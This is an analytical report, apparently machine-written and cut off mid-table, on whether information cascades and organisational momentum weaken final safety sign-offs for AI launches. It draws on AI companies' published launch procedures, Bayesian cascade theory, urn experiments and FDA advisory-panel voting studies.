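# Organisational momentum and information cascades in final safety sign-offs for AI launches

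## How AI companies approve a launch

Before an AI company releases a new model to the public, several teams test it and someone gives the final approval. Suppose the model has passed every earlier check: the capability tests stayed within limits, the safety team is satisfied, the staff who tried the model by hand had no serious complaints, and a small group of users liked it. The final reviewer can examine the evidence and form their own view, or accept the earlier verdicts. Because the approval looks the same either way, an outsider cannot easily tell which the reviewer did. The difference matters most when the earlier checks have all missed the same fault.

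A launch here means making a new or updated model available to users outside the company. Use by the company's own staff is called internal deployment. A sign-off is a recorded approval that a launch requires. The final reviewer is the person or body that signs off last, once the results of all other checks are in. A check is launch-blocking if failing it stops the launch, but many checks only inform the decision.

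In an information cascade, each reviewer rationally follows the earlier verdicts regardless of their own findings, so the later verdicts add no information. With organisational momentum, a launch becomes harder and more expensive to stop as plans, promises and spending accumulate around it, and it can go ahead even if a reviewer privately doubts the model.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of information cascades in an AI company's launch reviews, so the evidence comes from economic theory, experiments, drug-approval committees, accident inquiries and a few documented AI launches. This section starts with the companies' published rules because they set out who reads what and in which order. The rules show what a company has committed to do, but they are only weak evidence of how its meetings run.

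### The checks before the decision

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2 May 2025) describes the checks OpenAI runs before a launch. OpenAI published it days after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. For an update of this kind, staff test many small training changes separately, combine them into one candidate model and then put the candidate through the checks.

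Offline evaluations test the candidate model on fixed sets of questions, without live users. They cover mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and OpenAI treats the scores as a proxy for how useful people will find the model. Experienced model designers also talk to the model in sessions that staff call "vibe checks". They know the Model Spec, OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave, and look for faults that automated tests miss.

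Safety evaluations test whether the model meets the company's safety bar. In May 2025, OpenAI tested mostly for direct harm by a malicious user, but also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health. For models near the frontier of capability, staff also tested whether the model could help cause severe harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons, and red teams inside and outside the company attacked it to find weaknesses. OpenAI also used red teams for risky new products. Finally, OpenAI gave the new model to some users in a small A/B test and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the existing model.

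| Check | What it yields | Effect on a launch in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on fixed datasets | Informed the decision |
| Expert spot checks | Impressions and judgement | Informed the decision |
| Safety evaluations for misuse | A result against the safety bar | Launch-blocking |
| Frontier-risk tests and red teaming | Findings on severe harm and robustness | Launch-blocking by implication: OpenAI listed them under safety evaluations |
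| Hallucination and deception evaluations | Scores over time | Mostly tracked; did not block a launch directly |
| Small A/B tests | User ratings and usage data | Informed the decision |

A failed launch-blocking check stops a launch before it reaches the final reviewer. With the other checks, the reviewer has to weigh conflicting evidence, such as a good score against a tester's unease. OpenAI promised in the same post to treat behavioural faults such as deception as launch-blocking in future.

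In its published account, OpenAI placed the A/B test after the safety checks, but did not state whether the expert testers see the offline scores before they try the model. A tester who already knows that the scores are good may well judge an odd answer more leniently. OpenAI also did not name the person who makes the final decision; its account uses "we" throughout. Because the A/B test already gives some outside users access to the model, the final approval extends that access to more people.

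### Who recommends, who decides and who can overrule

Models that might cause severe harm go through a second, more formal process. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with a published policy for such risks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since replaced the versions METR compared, and the roles below are described as they appear in the newer versions.

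OpenAI's rules are the oldest of the three. The current version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) appears to be the second, dated 15 April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) applied it to Astra, then an upcoming model. Eleven days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the "critical" thresholds in it. No third version appears to be public, so the second is still the one to read, though the roles it sets out may soon change.

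Under that version, the Safety Advisory Group, a cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders, makes recommendations. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, accepts any remaining risk and decides whether to go ahead. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI (2025) had earlier said that the committee itself could delay a release until the company resolved safety concerns. For the European Union, the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited also oversee the most serious risks under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet new legal requirements.

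The advisory group is less independent than its place in the process suggests. Leadership appoints its members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot, in OpenAI's word, "filibuster". Because a launch can go ahead without the group's recommendation, that recommendation is not a sign-off in the sense defined above. The only approval the framework requires is leadership's, and leadership is the final reviewer unless the board steps in.

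Anthropic divides the final approval between two people. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. Anthropic does not specify what happens if the two disagree. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts the company's original promise to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, which Anthropic dropped when it rewrote the policy in February.

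The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, ordinarily learn of the decision afterwards. They must explicitly approve it only when the argument for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the claim that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. The policy does not say that either body can reverse an ordinary decision.

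The numbered review steps apply to Anthropic's Risk Reports, which cover all its publicly deployed models and come out every three to six months rather than with each release. If Anthropic launches a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public, it publishes a separate, shorter analysis of that model, but it does not specify whether this analysis goes through the same steps. The Responsible Scaling Officer must approve relevant deployment decisions "based on our risk assessments", which presumably covers launches between reports, but Anthropic does not list what the officer has to read first.

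Google DeepMind discloses the least about who decides. The newest version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) listed on its safety page is version 3.1, dated 17 April. Once a model reaches one of the framework's capability thresholds, the company may deploy it externally only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The sections on mitigation and governance do not identify the person or committee that gives this sign-off, or anyone who makes a recommendation or can overrule the decision. They mention legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures" but do not describe the procedures.

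### What reaches the final reviewer, and in what order

OpenAI first runs automated tests on every model within the framework's scope, having set in advance the scores that suggest a dangerous level of capability. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report, with any observations that affect how they should be interpreted. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and either judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for a "deep dive", such as expert red teaming or outside laboratory studies.

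When safeguards are needed, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could occur and the measures against each, gives the evidence that those measures work, and estimates the remaining risk. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. OpenAI asks the group to keep further demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

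The advisory group has access to the two reports and "all other relevant materials", and it may commission independent expert opinions. The only things leadership is required to see are the group's recommendation, the applicable risks and the rationale. Nothing in the framework stops a chief executive from reading the full reports or the raw results, and some may do so, but no rule requires it. A chief executive could therefore comply fully while relying on a recommendation from people who had relied on other people's summary of the tests.

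Anthropic gives its final reviewers more than a recommendation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the Risk Report, along with internal feedback on it and any external feedback available. The report must contain evaluation results, the safeguards in place and the reasoning on each threat, and it must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. However, the policy does not mention raw test output, and the report already includes its drafters' conclusion when the reviewers receive it.

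Formal outside review tends to come later. Anthropic usually seeks some feedback from trusted outsiders while the report is in draft. A full external review is compulsory only when a report covers models that could automate AI research and the public version omits important information, or when the Trust asks for one, a power that Anthropic (2026) added in April. External reviewers receive the report within a week of its submission to the board and the Trust, and have 30 days to comment. Because the executives approve the report before sending it to the board, the full review could easily arrive too late to affect their decision. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing this review before the board and the Trust conduct theirs, but the executives would still decide before it was finished.

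Google DeepMind assesses the capabilities of a new frontier model before its first external deployment. If the model reaches a capability threshold, staff develop safeguards and assess the remaining risk. At the higher thresholds, they also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The governance function reviews the risk assessment and any safety case. Google DeepMind does not specify whether the reviewers also receive the underlying test results.

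A negative early result can settle whether a model is acceptable to deploy. For the purposes of its framework, Google DeepMind deems a model acceptable for deployment if the first assessment finds that it reaches none of the thresholds. The framework describes no separate acceptance decision for such a model. OpenAI's advisory group still reviews a report in that case, but may recommend no further action. If the early tests underestimated the model's capabilities, a later reviewer who trusts them will repeat the error. To guard against this, Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level, and OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

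Companies also carry verdicts over from one model to the next. OpenAI ordinarily asks for no additional safety measures on a model that it has fine-tuned or distilled (trained to imitate a larger model) from one that stayed below its High threshold, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. Google DeepMind repeats its full assessment for a later version only if new capabilities could materially undermine the earlier justification. This is sensible, since repeating every test for every small update would leave staff less time for harder cases. But a final reviewer may therefore be relying on an approval given to a different model.

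None of the three published procedures has the final reviewer record a verdict before reading anyone else's. One of the basic conditions for an information cascade is that reviewers decide in sequence and can see earlier verdicts. Meeting this condition is not evidence that a cascade has occurred, because a careful reviewer can read a recommendation and still reject it.

### Whether dissent leaves a record

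Google DeepMind's sections on mitigation and governance contain no provision for recording disagreement. OpenAI's rules go further, but they mainly preserve the reasoning behind the outcome. The company documents the reports sent to the Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decision and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. Under its newer framework, OpenAI also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. It commits to publishing its reasoning for major deployments.

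OpenAI does not require its advisory group to vote or to record minority opinions, so a member who disagrees with the group's recommendation has no guarantee that the dissent will be recorded. Leadership does not have to disclose when it goes against a recommendation. Employees can report suspected breaches of the framework through a separate channel, but that is of less obvious use to someone who thinks the group followed every rule and misread the evidence.

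Anthropic comes closest to keeping objections alongside the decision. It asks staff to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and sends their feedback with the report to the two final reviewers, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board and the Trust later receive the same feedback. If there is an external reviewer, they must publicly state and explain any disagreement with the report's key claims. However, the drafters may use internal feedback to revise the report, and Anthropic does not specify whether an objection stays visible after a revision or whether the final reviewers must answer those that remain. About once a year, an outside party checks whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. This check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it could confirm that objections reached the chief executive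 without assessing whether the decision took proper account of them.

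## How later approvals can stop adding information

Two economics papers explain how people who reason carefully and want only the right answer can end up ignoring their own evidence and following others, as a reviewer might follow colleagues' verdicts. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) named this an informational cascade, and *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) independently reached much the same conclusion.

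Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch use journal review as one example. A referee who learns that another journal has already rejected a paper has reason to think less of it, because no referee can judge quality perfectly. A third referee who knows of two rejections has even more reason. Only rejections can accumulate, because the first acceptance ends the process. In a launch review made up of launch-blocking checks, however, the first rejection stops the launch, so anyone late in the sequence has seen only approvals.

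### The reasoning, one reviewer at a time

Suppose several reviewers judge in a fixed order whether an AI model is safe or unsafe. Each reviewer makes a private finding, sees the earlier verdicts but not the findings behind them, and then approves or rejects the model. They all want to approve safe models and reject unsafe ones, consider the two mistakes equally bad, and know that their colleagues reason in the same way. The theory also assumes that the findings are independent, so one reviewer's mistake does not make another's more likely.

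Bayes' rule tells each reviewer how far to change their mind. In odds form it reads:

odds of "safe" after the evidence = odds before × (chance of that evidence if safe ÷ chance of it if unsafe)

Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe at the start, and each private finding is right 70% of the time. These numbers, and the results calculated from them below, are illustrations. Nobody has measured how often a launch reviewer's finding is right. The odds that the system is safe start at 1:1. A favourable finding multiplies them by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and an unfavourable one multiplies them by 3/7, so one of each cancels out. A reviewer left with even odds follows their own finding. The survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) uses this rule.

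The first reviewer has only their own finding to go on. If it is favourable, there is a 70% chance that the model is safe, so the reviewer approves it.

The second reviewer can infer the first reviewer's finding from the approval. A second favourable finding raises the odds to 49:9, a probability of about 84%. An unfavourable one brings them back to 1:1, and the second reviewer then follows their own finding and rejects. Anyone who sees the second verdict can therefore infer the second finding too.

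The third reviewer sees two approvals and starts from odds of 49:9 that the model is safe. An unfavourable finding lowers the odds only to 7:3, so the model still looks 70% likely to be safe. The third reviewer therefore approves whatever they find. The fourth reviewer knows this, so they learn nothing from the third approval and start from the same odds of 49:9, as does every later reviewer, including the final one.

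The reviewers have all reasoned correctly, and the third is more likely to be right by approving than by rejecting. But later reviewers never learn what the third one found. In practice, even more information may be missing, because examining a model takes time. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their survey that people who can observe others have less incentive to gather information themselves. A reviewer who is going to approve anyway has little reason to spend a week on tests, and so may never produce a finding of their own.

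A cascade can start even sooner if people already lean slightly one way. Banerjee imagines 100 people choosing between two restaurants, with a 51% chance that restaurant A is better. Ninety-nine of them have private information favouring B, but the one whose information favours A chooses first. The second person's information cancels out the first person's, so the second person falls back on the initial 51% chance and chooses A, as does everyone after them. Similarly, if launch reviewers began with a 51% presumption that a model was safe, a single approval would lead the second reviewer to approve regardless of their own finding.

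### Five reviewers who each hold a veto

Suppose five reviewers each have a veto, and each independently reaches the correct finding 70% of the time. If they all follow their own findings, an unsafe model gets through only when all five are wrong, which happens 0.3^5 = 0.24% of the time. A safe model gets through only when all five are right, which happens 0.7^5 = 17% of the time. If the last three reviewers defer, only the first two findings affect the result, so unsafe models get through 9% of the time and safe ones 49%. An approved model has five sign-offs in either case, but the deferring chain lets unsafe models through about 37 times as often.

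In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) compare a hierarchy, in which a project needs approval from a lower office and then a higher one, with what they call a polyarchy, in which either of two firms can take the project on. If each examiner approves a given project with probability p, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability p(2 − p). On the figures above, the hierarchy accepts 49% of good projects and 9% of bad ones, while the polyarchy accepts 91% and 51%. The hierarchy therefore rejects more bad projects but also more good ones, and each additional independent veto strengthens both effects. Reviewers who defer don't add an independent veto, so a five-level hierarchy whose last three reviewers defer works like a two-level one.

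Independent vetoes are still not always the best arrangement. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) shows that majority rule is best when reviewers are equally prone to both kinds of mistake and a project picked at random has an average value of zero. The example meets both conditions.

| Arrangement (illustrative figures) | Unsafe models approved | Safe models approved | Average error rate |
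|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| Five independent vetoes | 0.24% | 17% | 42% |
| Five vetoes, last three defer | 9% | 49% | 30% |
| Majority of five independent reviewers | 16% | 84% | 16% |

If approving an unsafe model is as bad as blocking a safe one, the deferring chain does better than five independent vetoes, because five vetoes block far too many safe models when half the models are safe. The vetoes do better if approving an unsafe model does several times as much harm as blocking a safe one, which is presumably why a company would give so many people a veto.

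Sah and Stiglitz also showed that a hierarchy can become less strict without anyone following a particular verdict. Later in the 1985 paper, they let each office choose how demanding to be. The lower office knows that the higher one will check its decision, and the higher office knows that the lower one has already checked the project, so both set a lower bar than the independent firms would. With these lower standards, the hierarchy no longer necessarily rejects more bad projects than the firms do. In a launch review, a safety team might let a borderline result pass because senior staff will look at it, while the senior staff assume that the team was strict.

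### Long chains without vetoes

If a rejection does not stop the process, a cascade can form in either direction. Suppose reviewers advise one after another and the company acts on the last verdict. The first two findings are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, and either outcome starts a cascade. In the remaining 42% of cases, the two verdicts cancel out and the next pair starts afresh. The chain therefore has a 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or 15.5%, probability of eventually settling on the wrong answer, and adding reviewers to a long chain does not reduce it.

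By contrast, when nine reviewers all follow their own findings, the majority is wrong 9.9% of the time, and the majority of a larger group is wrong less often. In the long chain, only three or four people on average use their own findings before the cascade begins.

The loss is much smaller for a short chain. With five reviewers in sequence, the last verdict is wrong 18% of the time, compared with 16% for a majority vote of five independent reviewers. In this example, cascades alone would reduce accuracy only slightly for a company that has four or five reviewers and follows the last one's verdict. They matter more if the company adds reviewers because it believes each one makes the decision safer.

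The results also depend on how people decide when their evidence is evenly balanced. In their original example, Bikhchandani and colleagues had such people toss a coin instead of following their own finding. Under that rule, a long chain of reviewers whose individual findings are 70% accurate ends up wrong about 25% of the time, because the second reviewer sometimes approves on a coin toss and the third cannot tell whether that happened.

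### How far launch reviews fit the theory

Launch reviewers often see more than a list of approvals. If everyone could see all the earlier findings as well as the verdicts, no cascade would form. The third reviewer's unfavourable finding would stay on the record even if that reviewer approved, and enough such findings would eventually change the decision. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues uses this arrangement as its benchmark for good learning because, under it, a long enough sequence of people almost always reaches the right answer.

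How well cascade theory describes a company's sign-off process varies by step. It fits OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group poorly, because the group can read the full reports. It fits leadership better, because they need not see much more than the group's recommendation. The internal feedback that reaches Anthropic's final reviewers should preserve more of the contrary evidence. Still, nobody can pass on everything they know. Sah and Stiglitz assume that each person reduces their information to a yes or a no because sharing all of it would be impractical or impossible. Meetings can recover some of what is lost if the people with unfavourable findings describe them.

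Reviewers can also report how confident they are, and if they do so precisely and honestly, no cascade can form. Suppose each reviewer had to state the probability that the model was safe. After two favourable findings, the stated figure would be 84%. A third reviewer would then say 93% after a favourable finding or 70% after an unfavourable one. The third reviewer would approve in either case, but the fourth could work out the third's finding from the number.

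A coarse scale gives much weaker protection. With any fixed set of grades, such as red, amber and green, some grade will cover a range of opinions, and a cascade can form inside that range. Adding grades usually delays the cascade and makes it more likely to be correct. But according to the survey, an extra option sometimes makes matters worse, because people settle on an attractive middle choice before using their own information. "Approve with monitoring" could easily become that choice in a launch review.

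After two approvals in the example, only a finding that is right more than about 84% of the time would change the third reviewer's mind. A red team that has clearly got past the safeguards has evidence that strong, so its members have no reason to defer to the earlier approvals. In theory, if reviewers occasionally find arbitrarily strong evidence, a wrong consensus always breaks eventually. But this may take a very long time, and a launch review has only a handful of people. The chance of a decisive discovery therefore weakens the case for expecting cascades but doesn't rule them out.

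### When reviewers share the outcome

In *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections*, Dekel and Piccione (2000) question whether cascade theory applies to committees. In the original cascade models, each person's choice determines only their own outcome. Committee members share a single outcome, and one member's vote changes it only if the others are split closely enough for that vote to be decisive. A sensible member should therefore consider what would have to be true for their vote to matter.

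Seeing earlier votes does not in itself produce a cascade. Suppose five reviewers decide by majority and each votes according to their own finding. If the first two approve and the third has an unfavourable finding, the third vote is decisive only if both remaining reviewers reject. The other four findings then cancel out, so the third reviewer should follow their own finding and reject. Dekel and Piccione prove a general version of this for voters whose information is equally good. If a common voting rule that uses everyone's private findings is stable when they all vote at once, it is also stable when they vote one after another, in any order.

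A shared interest in the result gives reviewers a way to avoid a cascade, but they may not take it. Dekel and Piccione report that Fey and Wit separately found a second stable pattern in a simple vote of this kind, in which people follow their own findings until one side leads by two, and then everyone joins the leading side. *Herding with collective preferences* (Ali and Kartik, 2012) likewise shows that herding can arise among people who care about what others do as well as what others know. According to *Herding driven by the desire to differ* (2019), people in Ali and Kartik's setup want others to take the correct action too.

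When every reviewer has a veto, however, a reviewer's vote is decisive only if everyone else approves. Someone voting in secret has to assume that everyone else has approved, and someone voting last can see it. Dekel and Piccione show that, for this reason, essentially the same voting patterns are stable whatever order the reviewers vote in. In the five-veto example, one stable pattern has two reviewers following their own findings while three always approve, and it is just as stable when all five vote simultaneously, without seeing each other's verdicts. Hiding earlier verdicts would therefore not be enough to reduce the approval rate for unsafe models to 0.24%. The reviewers would also have to report what they found without adjusting for what they expect their colleagues to have found.

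None of this gives the final reviewer much reason to discount earlier approvals. Nobody votes afterwards, and if the launch requires this last sign-off, the reviewer already knows that their decision settles the matter. The reviewer therefore goes back to weighing the simple odds, and has to judge how many of the earlier approvals were based on an independent look at the model.

### Why one disclosure can end a cascade

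More approvals do not strengthen the evidence behind a cascade. In the example, the odds stay at 49:9 after two approvals or fifty, as long as everyone understands that the later ones added nothing. If an outside tester then gives all the reviewers an unfavourable result that is as informative as one private finding, the odds fall to 7:3. If the next reviewer's own finding is also unfavourable, the odds become even and that reviewer rejects. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong still approves, but the verdict again depends on the reviewer's own finding, so the cascade is over.

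Bikhchandani and colleagues show that an even weaker disclosure can be enough under their coin-toss rule, because the second approval may have been decided by the toss. They also model a sequence of 1,000 people whose private findings are each right 75% of the time. With no public disclosures, the sequence ends in the correct cascade 81% of the time. This rises to 86% with an average of one disclosure over the whole sequence, and to 98% with an average of ten. A launch review is far too short for these percentages to apply, but disclosure helps for the same reason, because evidence that everyone can see adds to what the group knows even after verdicts have stopped doing so.

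Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch found that a vague disclosure before the first decision can leave some people worse off. The disclosure may sway the first reviewer enough that their verdict reveals less about their own finding. The second reviewer then loses more information from that verdict than they gain from the disclosure. A company that circulates a rough headline score before its reviewers start work could have this problem.

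A cascade is fragile only if people know how little evidence it rests on. A reviewer who mistakes five approvals for five independent findings will put the odds at about 69:1 in favour of safety. After the same unfavourable disclosure and an unfavourable finding of their own, they will still put the odds at almost 13:1.

Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that, unlike an information cascade, agreement based on penalties for dissent or a taste for conformity gets stronger as more people join. If approvals continue after credible new evidence becomes known to everyone, a pure information cascade is a poor explanation. The reviewers may instead be overestimating the earlier checks, protecting their reputations or facing a launch that has become too expensive to stop.

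### Deferring to experts and sharing a mistake

Following a colleague who knows more is often the right thing to do. Suppose a specialist in biological weapons, who is right 95% of the time, approves a model. A generalist, who is right 70% of the time, then reaches an unfavourable finding. The generalist should still put the odds that the model is safe at about 8:1. This is formally a cascade, because the generalist approves whatever they find. But the specialist's verdict rests on good evidence, and the generalist's finding would have added little. This becomes harmful if someone later counts the two approvals as two separate checks.

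Deference wastes more information when reviewers are closer in expertise. If the first reviewer is right 71% of the time and everyone else 70%, the second reviewer should follow the first even when their own finding disagrees, and so should everyone after them. The whole chain is then wrong 29% of the time. If the first reviewer is instead right 69% of the time, slightly less than the rest, the second has reason to use their own finding, and the error rate of a long chain falls to about 20%. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove in general that everyone from the third person on is better off when the first is slightly less accurate than the others rather than slightly more.

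It can therefore help to hear from the best-informed person later. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their survey that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and that US Navy courts do something similar. AI companies tend to have specialists review first and senior executives decide last. In this order, a final reviewer who defers is more likely to be deferring sensibly, but the last sign-off is less likely to be a second opinion.

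A different problem arises when all the reviewers rely on the same evidence. Suppose five people, each with a veto, read the results of one test that is right 70% of the time and have no other information. Even if they voted in secret, followed the evidence scrupulously and never deferred to one another, they would still approve 30% of unsafe models, compared with 0.24% if their findings were independent. When the test is wrong, all five reviewers are wrong, and only a different test could expose the mistake.

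Circulating the full test results can remedy a cascade because it lets later reviewers see what earlier ones found. But it can also make this problem worse by encouraging them to rely on those results instead of examining the model in another way. If a test misses a fault, reviewers who have seen the full results may agree on the wrong answer more confidently than reviewers who have not.

Reviewers' notes can help distinguish a cascade from shared reliance on a flawed test, if they are written before the reviewers see any verdicts. In a cascade, some of the people who approved would have recorded unfavourable findings. If they had all relied on the same flawed test, their notes would agree with their approvals. Without such notes, a run of approvals looks the same in both cases.

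## Whether expert reviewers defer to earlier verdicts

Cascade theory predicts that people will defer to earlier verdicts. This is easiest to test in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows what each person saw. Committees rarely record what members thought before they heard from one another, so researchers have to infer deference from the votes.

### Experiments with urns

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, asked volunteers to guess which of two urns the experimenters were using. One urn held two light balls and one dark ball, and the other held two dark and one light. Six people took turns drawing a ball in private, putting it back and announcing their guess to the others. They earned money for guessing correctly. A single draw pointed to the right urn two-thirds of the time, so if the first two guesses matched, they should have outweighed a contrary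 draw by the third person.

A cascade formed in 41 of the 56 rounds (73%) in which the early guesses leaned far enough one way to allow one. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment and added versions with majority rule and with rewards for conforming. They too observed substantial cascades.

People may still follow others less than they should. In *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010), Georg Weizsäcker pooled 13 experiments of this kind and used the participants' choices to work out which decision would have paid best in each situation. On average, people went against their own draw only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded about 2:1, whereas someone who only wanted to be right would switch as soon as the odds passed 1:1.

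In the earlier launch example, a third reviewer with an unfavourable finding faces odds of 7:3 that the model is safe. The average participant in Weizsäcker's data would therefore approve, but only just. Reluctance to defer makes the individual slightly less accurate but gives later reviewers more information. It should also make cascades less likely among real people than among the perfectly rational reviewers in the theory.

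The volunteers had no expertise to defend and could not discuss the evidence. They also knew exactly how reliable each draw was, whereas no launch reviewer knows exactly how reliable a colleague's tests are.

### How drug panels changed their voting

The best evidence on experts comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which sends difficult decisions about new drugs and medical devices to advisory committees. The members are mostly outside doctors and scientists, with some patient and consumer representatives. They receive briefing material from the agency and the manufacturer, usually spend a day on presentations and discussion, and then vote on questions such as whether the product is safe enough.

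Until mid-2007, members generally voted aloud in turn, giving their reasons as they went. At a 1999 meeting on Vioxx, a painkiller that its manufacturer later withdrew, the chair asked a Dr Katona to vote first on one question. Dr Katona replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

On 1 August 2007, the committees switched to simultaneous voting. Members now press electronic buttons, and they reveal and explain their votes only after voting has closed. The FDA wanted to stop earlier votes from influencing later ones, and cited Banerjee's work on herding as one of its reasons. Because the agency publishes full transcripts, researchers can compare what the committees did under each procedure.

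### How many votes were herded

Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, collected 10,466 votes cast from 1996 to August 2014 on 813 yes-or-no questions about new drugs. Panel members voted in sequence on 375 of the questions and simultaneously on 438. They were unanimous on 48% of the sequential questions and 29% of the simultaneous ones.

Herding would produce a difference like this, but so would a run of easier drugs before 2007. After adjusting for the type of question, the opinion of the FDA's own reviewers and other characteristics, Newham and Midjord found that members were still about 6 percentage points more likely to match the previous vote when the panel voted in sequence. They considered this consistent with herding but not conclusive.

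They also built a statistical model of how a panel member votes. The members share a starting belief about the drug, and each has a private assessment of it. They vote yes if they are confident enough that yes is the right answer. Some rely only on their own assessment, while others also consider the votes they have heard. When members vote simultaneously, nobody can follow anyone else, so those votes help to show how reliable and how cautious members are. The order of yes and no votes on the sequential questions then helps to show how many members considered earlier votes.

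On these estimates, a member's private assessment is wrong about 20% of the time, and 48% of members take earlier votes into account. Newham and Midjord describe about half of members as willing to vote against their private assessment. However, only about 9% of sequential votes were herded, meaning that the member voted differently than they would have on their own assessment alone.

The second figure is much lower because earlier votes change a member's vote only when the member's own view is fairly close to the threshold for voting yes. Suppose private assessments run from 0, strongly against the drug, to 1, strongly in favour. With Newham and Midjord's estimates and even odds at the start, a member votes yes if their assessment is above about 0.56. If the first member votes yes, a second member who takes that vote into account needs an assessment above only about 0.27 to vote yes. The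 first vote therefore changes the second only for assessments between 0.27 and 0.56, and roughly a quarter fall in that range. About half of members ignore earlier votes, so a yes from the first member changes the second member's vote about one time in eight. The average over the whole panel is lower, partly because the first voter has nobody to follow.

A herded vote can still be correct, since the earlier voters may have been right. Newham and Midjord also calculated how often someone who saw all the votes would reach the right conclusion about the drug, and found that this happened more often with simultaneous voting than with sequential voting. The difference was larger when members' own information was poor, and when they naively treated every earlier vote as an independent opinion.

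Temporary members were more likely to follow others than regular members were (55% against 38%). Something similar might happen when a company brings in a specialist for a single launch, although the specialist would presumably know more about the subject than the people they were following.

These estimates have two weaknesses. Before 2007, members explained their votes as they cast them, so a good argument could have changed a later voter's mind. The model counts this as herding because it includes the votes but not the reasons. It also doesn't account separately for the discussion before the vote. If the 2007 switch changed how members discussed a drug, votes after the switch are a less reliable guide to how the earlier panels would have voted independently.

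### Less copying or better discussion

The discussions do seem to have changed. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study in *Management Science*, analysed the transcripts of 563 meetings on drugs and devices from 1999 to 2016, which included 1,091 votes. The share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% before the switch to 26% afterwards. Adjusting for differences in the products, members and questions removes roughly a third of that drop, leaving a fall from 44.5% to 32.1%.

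The researchers used software that places words of similar meaning close together to measure how broad each discussion was. The more spread out a meeting's words were, the more varied its subjects. By this measure, discussions became broader after the switch. Members also directed more of their questions to named colleagues, up from 8.0% to 9.9%, and shared speaking time more equally.

The proposed explanation is that members who expect to hear other people's votes can stay passive during the discussion, while those who must vote without hearing them have a reason to find out beforehand what their colleagues know. Broader discussion accounted for an estimated 52.5% of the fall in unanimity. Once the researchers controlled for it, the remaining effect of the voting procedure was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

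These results are still compatible with a fair amount of herding before 2007, because the remaining effect was nearly half of the total and was estimated imprecisely. The 52.5% figure is also less certain than the fall in unanimity itself, because a drug with complicated evidence could well produce both a wider discussion and a split vote. The researchers controlled for several signs of a difficult case, but are unlikely to have captured all of them.

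The two studies differ on how much herding is needed to explain the votes. In Newham and Midjord's simulations, sequential voting raises the share of unanimous results from 9% to 25% when the starting belief is even, and from 28.5% to 42.6% when it favours the drug. Herding alone could therefore account for the whole adjusted fall. But the simulations vary only whether members can see earlier votes, so they cannot detect an effect of discussion, and the transcripts suggest that discussion did have an effect. Both mechanisms probably contributed, and 9% is probably too high an estimate of pure copying, though neither study shows by how much.

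### Whether the recommended drugs were safer

More disagreement is useful only if it leads to better recommendations. The *Management Science* researchers followed 215 drugs that a panel had recommended and the FDA had approved. They counted how many the manufacturers later withdrew or discontinued for safety or efficacy reasons, and how many later received a new or strengthened boxed warning, the most serious safety warning the FDA puts on a drug's label.

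| Later event | After a sequential vote | After a simultaneous vote | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn or discontinued | 8.6% (6 of 70) | 3.4% (5 of 145) | 0.25, not significant |
| First boxed warning | 32.6% (14 of 43) | 8.8% (6 of 68) | 0.06, significant |
| Stronger boxed warning | 22.2% (6 of 27) | 18.2% (14 of 77) | 4.7, not significant |

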